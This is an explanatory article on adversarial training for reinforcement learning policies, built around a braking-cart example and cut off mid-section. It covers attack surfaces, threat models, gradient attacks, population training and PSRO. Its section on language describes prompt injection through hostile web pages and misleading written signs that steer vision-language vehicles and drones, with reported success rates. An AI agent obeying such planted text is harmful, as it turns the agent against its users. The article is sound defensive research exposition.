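# Adversarial training for reinforcement learning policies: attacks on observations, actions, environments and language

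## What adversarial training is and where a policy can be attacked

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually simulated, and after each step receives a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. Over many attempts, the program adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action based on what the program observes. Policies play games, steer robots and manage power grids. A language model that reads web pages and sends e-mail for its user is also a policy.

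A policy that does well in its simulator may still fail when the real floor has less grip than the simulated one, or when someone changes a camera image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by having an attacker interfere while the policy learns, so that the policy has to earn its reward despite the interference. The attacker may be a fixed algorithm or a second trained model. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls adversarial training the most used defence against such attacks. It also recommends the method where there is no deliberate attack, since a policy that copes with a hostile attacker has a fair chance of coping with worn brakes and faulty sensors too.

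### The decision process

In an invented example, a cart rolls at 2 metres per second along a table 10 metres long and must stop before the far edge. Full braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop. Its score is the number of metres it has covered when it stops, or zero if it falls. The policy brakes fully once the position reading reaches 8.5 metres and keeps braking, so the cart stops at 9.5 metres and scores 9.5.

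The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$ (here the cart's true position and speed), a set of actions $A$ (how hard to brake), a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Most real policies never get the true state. They get an observation $x$, such as a position reading, which an observation function $O(x \mid s)$ produces from the state $s$. This makes the model a partially observable Markov decision process. The policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after observation $x$. Many policies use the whole history of observations, but the notation shows only one to keep the formulas readable.

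The return is the sum of rewards over a run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If we ignore discounting and the cart is at 8.9 metres, still at full speed, braking now has a Q-value of 9.9. Rolling on for another half second has a Q-value of zero, because the cart can no longer stop in time. Gaps like this matter for attacking a policy as well as for choosing actions, because they mark the moments when one wrong action greatly reduces the return.

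### The max-min objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Adversarial training looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst interference that the rules allow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ J(\pi, \delta)$$

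Here $\delta$ is one interference, $\Delta$ is the set of all permitted ones, and $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $\delta$. The limit that defines $\Delta$ is the attacker's budget. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the policy is fixed first, and the attacker then chooses the interference that most reduces its expected return.

Suppose the attacker may shift the cart's position reading by up to 0.6 metres either way. If the reading is 0.6 metres short, the policy that brakes at a reading of 8.5 really brakes at 9.1, and the cart goes over. That policy's clean return, the return with nobody attacking, is 9.5, and its attacked return is zero. With the same short reading, a policy that brakes at 8.3 stops the cart at 9.9. The attacker's best move against this second policy is to make the reading too long, so that the cart brakes early and stops at 8.7. Its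 clean return is therefore 9.3 and its attacked return is 8.7. It gives up 0.2 metres of clean return to avoid a return of zero under attack, and most methods in this field make some version of that trade.

Whether it is worth giving up clean return for robustness depends on the size of the attacker's budget. With a budget of 5 metres, the cart would have to brake at a reading of about 3.9. Its clean return would drop to 4.9, and the attacker could stop it one metre from the start. In the extreme case, described by Schott and colleagues, a policy that must work equally well in every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions at random. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues confine the attacker to a set $B(s)$ of permitted false states for each true state $s$, typically its near neighbours,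 so that the observation stays meaningful though inaccurate. A budget can also be too small. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the right size is harder to find here than in image classification. Perturbations compound from step to step, so a strong attacker can make the task unsolvable and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while a weak one teaches it little.

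Training also achieves less than the formula specifies, because nobody can search every permitted interference in a realistic task. In practice, as Schott and colleagues describe it, training optimises a particular attacker against the policy and the policy against that attacker. The resulting policy withstands the attacks this attacker found, but a better attacker may find others.

### Four ways to the same fall

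The attack surface is the part of the decision process that an attacker can change. An attacker can make a policy fail by changing any one of its observations, actions, environment or language input.

In an observation attack, the position reading is 0.6 metres short, so the cart brakes at 9.1 metres and could not stop before 10.1. In an action attack, the policy outputs a full-braking command at the right moment, but only 60 per cent of it reaches the brake. The stopping distance grows from 1 metre to 1.67, so the cart could not stop before 10.17 metres. In an environment attack, someone has made the floor slippery. Full braking slows the cart only 60 per cent as fast, so it again could not stop before 10.17 metres. If the cart takes written orders, a language attack could change "Brake at 8.5 m" to "Brake at 9.5 m". The cart would then leave the table at about 1.4 metres per second, even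 though the sensor, brake and floor were all working normally.

These attacks are plausible in practice. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) lists practical routes for the three older surfaces. An attacker can put malicious software into the program that processes camera images, tamper with the Bluetooth signals that carry commands to a motor, change the surface of a road or shift the weight inside a robot. For language, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests misleading written signs placed in view of drones and vehicles steered by models that interpret both images and text. The signs succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of attempts against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against a simulated drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87 per cent.

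### Five elements, two components

Schott and colleagues give the most careful classification of the non-linguistic attacks. They distinguish what an attacker *perturbs*, which is one element of a single step, from what the perturbation *alters*, which is a component of the decision process as the policy experiences it. Their classification has five elements and two components.

| Element perturbed | When | On the cart | Component altered |
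|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Before the policy decides | The position reading is short | Observation function $O$ |
| Action | After the decision, before execution | The brake gets a weaker command | Transition function $T$ |
| Current state | After the decision, before the action takes effect | Someone shoves the cart forward just as the command goes out | Transition function $T$ |
| Transition | While the action takes effect | The floor is slippery | Transition function $T$ |
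| Next state | After the step, before the next decision | Someone shoves the cart, and the policy then reads its new position | Transition function $T$ |

A tampered brake command and a slippery floor are in the same column because both put the cart's stopping point at 10.17 metres. The policy can't distinguish them, since in both cases it gave the usual command and the cart slowed less than usual. The two kinds of shove differ because a shove to the current state makes the policy's last decision out of date, whereas the policy can still react to a shove to the next state.

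The difference between actions and environments is still useful to someone building a training run, though. Observations and actions are lists of numbers passed from one piece of code to another, so an attacker can alter them in any simulator. Attacking the other three elements requires a simulator with settings the attacker can change, such as friction or the position of another car. Action attacks are therefore easier to set up than environment attacks, but they are also narrower, since changing a brake command cannot put an obstacle on the track.

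A false observation does harm only if it changes the policy's decision. If the cart reads its position as 3 metres when it is really at 3.6, it still keeps rolling, as it should, so the error does no harm. A change to the transition function, however, affects everything that follows, even if the policy makes the same decisions.

The table leaves out rewards because a finished policy no longer uses them. Poisoning the training data is a different problem, and *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) treats it separately from attacks on a finished policy.

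### What "state attack" means

The phrase "state attack" is confusing because it usually refers to a false observation, not a change to the true state. This usage owes much to Zhang and colleagues, who call their model the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this model, the attacker replaces the policy's view of the true state $s$ with a false state $\nu(s)$. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$, which the attacker has not changed. In their example, a car plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

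Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the robust Markov decision process, an older model in which the policy sees the true state but faces the most harmful transition probabilities from a permitted set. That model suits changes in physical quantities such as mass or length. It also covers an attacker who moves the cart or greases the floor under it, because these actions change the world itself. Wu and colleagues, however, group false observations and manipulated environments together as attacks that perturb the "state space", so readers cannot tell from that label alone which one a paper has studied.

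An attack is on the observation if an accurate, independent measurement would contradict what the policy sees, and on the environment if the measurement would confirm that the cart has moved. The remedies differ because a second position sensor may expose a false reading, but more position sensors cannot restore a floor's grip.

Researchers also disagree about whether partial observability already covers attacks on observations. Schott and colleagues treat the attacker as part of an altered observation function, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the ordinary partially observable model cannot capture worst-case observations. Both can be right, depending on the attacker. If the attacker is fixed, its false readings follow fixed probabilities and the ordinary model applies. The max-min objective, however, assumes an attacker that chooses its readings in response to the policy, so their probabilities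 are not fixed.

### Where language fits

Schott and colleagues mention language models only when discussing future work, and their classification has no class for text. The decision process can be extended to text fairly easily, however. *IterInject* (2026) describes a language-model agent that, at each step, takes in its instruction, its earlier actions and their results, and then produces the next action, a call to some tool. *RAISED* (2026) describes how the environment responds: the tool call changes its state and returns an observation, such as a search result or an e-mail. Under this description, an instruction is something the policy observes, so an attacker who rewrites it carries out an observation attack.

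A hostile web page is harder to classify. Planting text in a page to make a model depart from its instructions is known as prompt injection. *IterInject* models the page as a corrupted observation, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, likewise describes malicious text as arriving through the observations and pulling the agent's beliefs away from the true state. By the tape-measure test, however, the page is part of the environment, because the attacker changed the page itself and the browser displays it accurately. The same is true of a notice beside the cart's track that reads "Brake at 9.5 m". The camera captures the notice accurately, and the agent's mistake is to obey it, so a better camera wouldn't help. But an agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because it must follow some of them to finish the job. *RAISED* gives the example of a site that asks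 the user to enter a code sent to their inbox.

The deeper difficulty is setting the attacker's budget, which limits how far an attack can change the input. For images and sensor readings, the natural measure is the distance between the true input and the false one. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps out of 255. In *Position*, a paper critical of recent work on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that resisting attacks within this limit was only ever a necessary condition for safety, though the limit let researchers compare defences. They argue that no meaningful limit exists for language models, because any input might set off the forbidden behaviour.

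The cart example shows that the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much an instruction has changed. Replacing "Brake at 8.5 m" with "Brake at 9.5 m" changes one character and makes the cart fall, while a polite paragraph that asks for braking at 8.5 metres changes nearly every character and does no harm. Burbano and colleagues give a case in which the words stayed the same. A driving system correctly ignored a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours.

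Researchers can instead limit the attacker's access. In *IterInject*, the attacker controls one outside source, such as an e-mail or document, and may write anything in it. In the experiments of Burbano and colleagues, the attacker may show the vehicle a sign but may not touch the vehicle or break into its software. These limits are sensible, but they restrict where the attacker can write without bounding how harmful the text can be, so the set $\Delta$ in the max-min formula has no clear boundary.

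### The questions that define a threat model

A claim that a policy is robust applies to a particular attacker. A threat model specifies what that attacker sees, what it can change, what it knows, what its goal is, and how often it can act.

What an attacker sees during a run is separate from what it knows about the policy's internals. The general attacker in Schott and colleagues' survey sees the true state, the observation and the chosen action at every step, which is more than the policy itself sees. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which small change to the input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may have other knowledge or access, so Xiao and colleagues also record whether the attacker knows the network's architecture and whether it can send the network queries. The attackers in *IterInject* and in Burbano and colleagues'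 work are both black-box, but only the attacker in Burbano and colleagues' work knows the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model.

What an attacker can change depends on the surface, the budget and whether the change is physically possible. Xiao and colleagues tabulate twelve attacks and mark only one, a search over environment settings, as physically possible.

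An attacker may try to lower the return or to bring about one specific outcome, such as a crash at a chosen spot. Schott and colleagues also distinguish attackers that aim for the largest immediate change in the policy's action from those that plan for damage over the whole run. On the cart, the first kind could waste its effort, because a jolt of braking at 2 metres is a large change of action but barely lowers the return.

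The budget should also cover frequency. Behzadan and Munir suggest limiting both how many pixels an attacker may change in a frame and how often it may change a frame. Limiting frequency alone may give very little protection, since they report experiments on Atari games in which well-timed attacks on 25 per cent of the observations did as much damage as attacks on all of them. The cart is even more fragile. A false reading lasting 0.3 seconds, while the cart travels from 8.5 to 9.1 metres, is enough to send it over.

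Changing any one answer can change whether a policy is judged robust. The cart that brakes at 8.3 metres withstands every false reading up to 0.6 metres. It also survives the weakened brake, by three centimetres, though nobody trained it for that. With both at once, it would need 10.57 metres of table. If the cart follows written orders, its margin doesn't protect it from a notice telling it to brake at 9.5 metres.

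## Setting up the training loop: attacker, schedule and strength

The max-min objective defines a robust policy but gives no recipe for training one. In practice the recipe is much the same for every attack surface:

1. Pretrain the policy with no attacker until its clean return stops rising.
2. Build the attacker. Fix what it may change and by how much. If it is a model that has to learn, train it against the frozen policy.
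3. Alternate updates. Train the policy for a block of steps against the frozen attacker, then train the attacker against the frozen policy, and repeat.
4. Adjust the budget between blocks. Raise it when the policy copes easily, and lower it when the policy has stopped earning reward.
5. Select the checkpoint. Save the policy at intervals and keep the version that does best on attacks and conditions that played no part in training.

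The first three steps follow the general template of Schott and colleagues. Some researchers skip the pretraining, but it helps because a policy that can't yet do its task fails with or without an attacker, so it learns nothing from the interference. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), which pits a task-setting teacher model against a student, lists this "cold start" among the basic difficulties of adversarial training.

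### What an attacker costs

The cheapest attackers use the gradient of the policy's own network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is when the input is $x$ and the correct answer is $y$. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss, and FGSM moves the number in that direction by the full budget $\epsilon$. A policy isn't given correct answers, so the attacker usually replaces $y$ with the policy's own unattacked choice and pushes the output away from it.

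FGSM changes each pixel only slightly, but all the changes push the policy's output the same way. Suppose a policy computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a 42-by-42 image, with weights of equal magnitude. FGSM shifts the sum by 1,764 times the effect of one pixel. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by only 42 times that effect, the square root of 1,764. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used images of this size from the Atari game Pong and found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. In many of the Atari experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a budget of 0.001 was enough to halve the return. Rounding to 8 bits per pixel erases a change that small, so a real attacker would have to make it after that conversion.

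Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\Bigl(x^{k} + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{B(x)}$ moves the result back to the nearest point in the permitted set $B(x)$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that the loss of an image classifier levels off after a few such iterations. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no other attacker using only gradients would do much better. For a policy, though, this conjecture covers only an attack on a single decision, not on the whole run.

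An attacker without the network's weights can use query-based search, changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. Xiao and colleagues also describe a shortcut in which the attacker trains a copy to imitate the policy, computes gradients on the copy and applies the resulting perturbation to the original. Someone training their own policy already has the weights, so query-based search is mainly useful to them when part of the system has no usable gradient.

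The remaining option is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, usually with the negative of the policy's reward as the attacker's reward. Such an attacker can plan over a whole run. It also needs no gradient through the simulator, so it is the usual choice for changing friction or pushing a robot.

| Attacker | Cost to build | Cost per attacked step | What it needs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
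| FGSM | None | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| PGD | None | Tens to hundreds of each | Weights |
| Query-based search | None | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes | Outputs |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Training a whole extra model | One forward pass | Its behaviour over many runs |

These estimates come from Schott and colleagues, who also estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. On that basis, FGSM takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per attacked step, PGD with 20 iterations takes 60, and a search with 500 queries takes 500. Over 30 million training steps, the totals are 90 million, 1.8 billion and 15 billion. A learned attacker needs only 30 million, but that excludes the compute for training it, which has to continue because the policy keeps changing.

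### Fixed attackers and co-training

The simplest schedule builds the attacker once and never updates it. This is stable, but the policy can overfit to that one attacker and stay vulnerable to every other. Schott and colleagues point out that a learned attacker may also behave erratically as the policy improves, because the policy visits states that were absent from the attacker's training. A fixed gradient attacker still targets the original policy's weights, so its perturbations may have little effect on the new policy.

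Co-training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the policy. When both are language models, papers often call this self-play. The main setting is the number of updates each gets per block. If the attacker changes too fast, the policy keeps facing a different problem and training becomes unstable. If the policy trains for too long against one frozen attacker, it gets worse at handling earlier ones. Schott and colleagues report that practitioners typically give the attacker more updates than the policy.

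Even perfectly tuned co-training can fail to settle. In the game of matching pennies, for example, the policy and the attacker each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the policy scores +1 and the attacker −1; otherwise the scores are reversed. Suppose both start on heads. The attacker's best response is to switch to tails, which lowers the policy's score to −1. The policy's best response is to switch to tails too, which brings its score back to +1. The attacker then returns to heads and the policy follows. This cycle can repeat forever without making the policy any harder to beat, even though each update succeeds against the current opponent.

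The policy can escape the cycle by randomizing. If it plays heads with probability $p$, its expected score is $2p-1$ against heads and $1-2p$ against tails, so the attacker can hold it to $-|2p-1|$. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an expected score of 0 whatever the attacker does. Averaging the policy's snapshots over the cycle gives the same strategy, because each side played heads half the time, even though the attacker could exploit any single snapshot.

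Neural fictitious self-play builds on this idea. In the version *XDO* (2021) describes, each player trains one network to beat the opponent and a second to imitate the average of its past best responses. The player uses the first network in 10 per cent of episodes and the second in the rest.

### Training against a population

Another way to get a mixture is to keep several attackers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why a mixture is needed with a robot that walks east while an attacker blows wind from the north or south. If the robot faces one predictable attacker, it learns to lean against the wind and may fall when the wind stops. Making the attacker random at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out on average. Training has to draw a different attacker for each run so that the robot learns that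 a strong wind may blow from either side for the whole run.

One method starts several attackers from different random weights, picks one at random for each episode and updates it with the data from that episode. Policies trained against a single attacker had high returns against that attacker but very poor returns against attackers from other training runs. Policies trained against three attackers performed well against both their own attackers and those from other runs.

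The benefit for unfamiliar physics varied a lot. Vinitsky and colleagues measured it on simulated robots whose body parts had altered friction. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was 472 with no attacker in training, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. For the four-legged Ant, the return barely changed, at 3,206 with one attacker, 3,272 with three and 3,203 with five. All the attackers share a fixed number of training steps, so each one in a larger population learns less, which may be why Hopper's results peaked at three. The researchers say they have no firm explanation for the benefit. The mixture of attackers may matter, or a larger population may be more likely to contain one strong attacker.

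### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Drawing attackers with equal probability takes no account of which ones are dangerous. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for games in general, computes the probabilities and expands the population as it goes. For a policy and an attacker it works like this:

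1. Start with one policy and one attacker, which may both act at random.
2. Run every policy against every attacker in simulation and enter the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Compute from the table a probability for each policy and each attacker. These two mixtures are the meta-strategies. A common choice is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures in which neither side can gain by changing its own.
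4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against attackers drawn from their mixture, and a new attacker against policies drawn from theirs. The opponents are frozen, so each is an ordinary single-agent training problem.
5. Add both to the population, fill in the new entries of the table and go back to step 3. Stop when neither newcomer does better than the mixture its side already has.

Suppose each side in matching pennies starts with only heads. In the first round the attacker adds tails. The equilibrium of the new payoff table has the attacker always playing tails, so in the second round the policy adds tails too. The table now covers the whole game, and its equilibrium is the even mixture, which no new strategy can improve on. PSRO stops there, whereas alternating best responses never settled on that mixture. Because PSRO returns a mixture, the deployed system has to draw one of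 its policies at random for each run.

The simpler schedules are special cases of step 3. PSRO becomes alternating best response if all the probability goes to the latest opponent, and fictitious play if the probability is split equally among all past opponents. Choosing a schedule therefore mostly means deciding how much weight to give old attackers.

The method is the older double oracle algorithm when the best responses are exact and step 3 uses a Nash equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the guarantee that once the table stops growing, its solution also solves the full game. The table often stays much smaller than the game, though in the worst case it has to include every possible strategy. Reinforcement learning only approximates a best response, which weakens the guarantee considerably. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that the training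 step takes a great deal of data and may still not find a good response. A run may therefore stop because the last attacker learned badly, even though a better one would have broken the policy.

Filling in the table also takes many simulations. Twenty policies and twenty attackers make 400 pairings, and adding one of each requires simulating 41 more. Lanctot and colleagues note that every newcomer may have to relearn the basics of the task, and they offer a version that trains a fixed number of generations in parallel. They criticise the Nash equilibrium because newcomers never practise against opponents that have zero probability, so they give every member of the population a minimum probability. GRAD, a later defence, uses PSRO against attackers on several surfaces.

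### How strong the attacker should be

A policy learns little from adversarial training if the budget is too small, and it may not learn at all if the budget is too large. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that adversarial training in deep Q-learning can degrade an agent so much that it never learns to play the game.

Most researchers try a grid of fixed strengths and keep the best, which takes a lot of compute and ignores the policy's progress during training. The alternative is to adjust the strength based on the results. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026), which trains drones to land at sea, does this by changing the turbulence. If the attacker wins fewer than 20 per cent of the runs in a batch, turbulence rises by 5 per cent, and if it wins more than 40 per cent, turbulence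 falls by 5 per cent. Otherwise it stays the same, and fixed limits keep the wind physically plausible. Turbulence takes 15 batches to double at that rate, so the policy has time to adjust. Schott and colleagues describe a similar feedback rule for attacks on actions.

Matching difficulty to ability can also save computing time. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains a driving policy on dangerous traffic situations that still have a safe way out, selected using a prediction of the policy's current ability. The policy reached the target crash rate after 564,274 steps, 59 per cent of the number ordinary adversarial training needed, and its final crash rate was 26 per cent lower in relative terms.

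A win rate is only an average, however. An attacker that wins 30 per cent of runs may be setting hard problems throughout, or easy ones in 70 per cent of runs and impossible ones in the rest. The policy learns much less in the second case, but the rule responds to both in the same way.

### Reward-preserving attacks

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by setting the strength separately in each state. Its example is a narrow bridge. In an open field, an agent can lose nearly all its sight and still recover, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving for state $s$ and action $a$ if

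$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q^{*}_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

Each $Q^{*}$ is the expected return of the best possible policy under this attack, under the worst attack in the budget, or under no attack. Suppose the best achievable expected return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attacker may use only attacks that leave a return of at least $2 + 0.6 \times 8 = 6.8$ achievable. At $\alpha = 0$ it may use any attack in the budget, and at $\alpha = 1$ it may use only attacks that leave a return of 10 achievable.

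The value of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose a bridge is worth 10 on a clean run and 0 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 and 5. If the attacker pushes each route down to its permitted minimum, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ the bridge is worth 6 and the detour 6.8, so the policy learns to take the detour. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the values are 8 and 7.4, so it learns to take the bridge. If the budget is so large that the worst attack reduces both routes to the same value, the policy prefers the route that is better on a clean run at every $\alpha$ above zero. It may then learn to recover from attacks, but it won't learn to avoid risky places.

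Nobody can compute these optimal values in a realistic task, so the training algorithm estimates them with neural networks. It also keeps a reference policy, a copy that lags behind the one in training. For an attack on observations, each step goes as follows:

1. Find the harmful direction. With $\hat q$ the learned Q-function and $\mu(x)$ the reference policy's action, the attacked observation will be $x' = x - \eta\, \nabla_x \hat q / \lVert \nabla_x \hat q \rVert_2$. The gradient runs through $\mu(x)$, so the change favours actions with a low expected return. Only the strength $\eta$ is still open.
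2. Estimate the reference policy's return with no attack and with a constant attack at the full budget $\eta_B$. Combine the two with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ to get the minimum return that the attack must leave.
3. Try 40 strengths, starting at $\eta_B$ and multiplying by 0.75 each time. Keep the largest one, $\eta^*$, whose predicted return is still above the minimum.
4. Draw the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that falls below $\eta^*$ 99 per cent of the time, and cap it at a higher limit $\eta_{B+}$.
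5. Show the policy the attacked observation and store the result.

After each batch of steps, the algorithm updates the policy, then the return estimates, and finally moves the reference policy's weights a tenth of the way towards those of the current policy. Step 4 draws the strength at random because the networks can predict returns only for strengths they were trained on. This also makes training milder than the definition suggests, since the average strength drawn is only about 22 per cent of $\eta^*$.

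The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers pretrained a policy for 20 million steps, then trained it under attack for 30 million more, with three random seeds per setting. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave strong returns at every tested strength. The best setting was $\alpha = 0.6$ with $\eta_B = 0.3$ and $\eta_{B+} = 0.5$.

Policies trained at a fixed attack strength were robust near that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the strength uniformly at random from zero to the budget gave broader robustness. The reward-preserving policy did better than both overall, including without an attack, although a few fixed-strength policies narrowly beat it at particular strengths.

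This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only one simulated robot and attacks on observations, and the tests included no attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The new method also had three settings to tune, while the random baseline had one, so with only three seeds, some of the new method's lead may come from the larger search. Training with a fixed attack budget also does not always produce a policy that resists only attacks of that strength. In the 2017 Pong experiments, a policy retrained with FGSM at one strength also resisted much weaker and much stronger FGSM attacks.

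### Reading the curves and choosing a checkpoint

The usual training curve, return against the current attacker, is close to useless alone, because a high value may mean a strong policy or a weak attacker. Most failures become visible when it is plotted with the clean return (with no attacker), the return against a stored set of attackers, and the attacker's current strength.

| What the curves do | Likely cause | What to change |
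|---|---|---|
| Return is high against the current attacker and low against stored or separately trained ones | The policy has overfitted to one attacker | Add attackers, or restart the attacker from random weights |
| Return against each stored attacker rises and falls in a repeating pattern | Co-training is going in circles | Draw opponents from the stored attackers as well as the latest |
| Clean and attacked returns both sink and stay low | The attacks leave nothing to learn | Cut the budget and raise it again in smaller steps |
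| Attacked return stays close to clean return from the first block | The attacker is weak | Raise the budget or give the attacker more updates |
| Attacked return rises while clean return falls | The policy sees too few normal runs | Mix in unattacked runs, or attack less often |
| In reward-preserving training, the chosen strength sticks at zero or at its limit | The return estimates are out of date | Update the estimating networks more often |

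The fourth pattern can look like success. You can check by running the attacker against the pretrained policy from step 1. If the attacker does great damage to that policy, the adversarially trained one has learned to resist it.

Raising the attack budget in steps that are too large can cause the third pattern. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trained drones to avoid moving obstacles while an attacker interfered, increasing the attack strength in steps of 0.25, 1.0 or 2.0. The smallest step gave the highest and steadiest rewards against an unfamiliar attack. With the larger steps, the value function collapsed and the drones became too cautious. For the fifth pattern, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) found that tying the probability of an attack to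 the policy's performance preserved more clean return than raising it on a fixed schedule.

The last checkpoint is often not the best, and clean performance is a poor guide for choosing among checkpoints. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their classifier's error on clean validation images had levelled off while its error on attacked images was still changing, so they used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop. For policies, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings by average return over a range of masses and frictions, and kept eight other tasks for the final test.

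## Training against false observations

The obvious defence against false observations is to include some in the policy's training. Early attempts mostly failed, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues formulated the state-adversarial Markov decision process in 2020.

### The state-adversarial decision process

As the first section described, the policy in this model acts on a false state $\nu(s)$ from the permitted set $B(s)$, while the environment moves on from the true state $s$. The attacker's choice depends only on the current true state, which leaves out attackers that coordinate their errors over time. With policy and attacker both fixed, the expected return satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

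$$\tilde V(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

The false state $\nu(s)$ appears only as the policy's input. Replacing it with whichever member of $B(s)$ makes the right-hand side smallest, and repeating the calculation until the values converge, gives the policy's value under the strongest attacker. Convergence is guaranteed because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Finding the strongest attacker for a fixed policy is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the false state it shows and its reward is the negative of the policy's.

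Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example from the same paper shows. In each of three states, the policy can stay or move on to the next, with state 3 leading back to state 1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker can show the policy any state in place of the true one.

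| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is the best when nobody attacks, earning 100 from every state. The attacker makes it always take the wrong action by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise. The other three policies ignore their observations, so the attacker can't affect them.

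A best policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, it must always stay there. But the attacker can show state 1 in either one, so the policy must also stay whenever it sees state 1. It then earns nothing from state 1, where a policy that flips a coin earns 50, so this example has no best policy. It also shows that a random policy can have an advantage no deterministic policy matches, which never happens in an ordinary decision process.

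This is a smaller obstacle in practice, because training maximises an average over starting states. One policy can be best on average even if different starting states favour different policies. If runs start equally often in all three states, always staying earns 66.7 on average and the coin flip earns 50. The result also covers only policies that use the current reading alone. A policy that remembers earlier readings can use them to estimate how likely each true state is.

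### Attacked training data was not enough

The early approach attacked some of the observations during training and changed nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tried it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. On the one-legged Hopper, ordinary PPO had a return of 3,168 without attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Attacking half of the training steps lowered these returns to 174 and 42, and attacking every step lowered them to 6 and 4.

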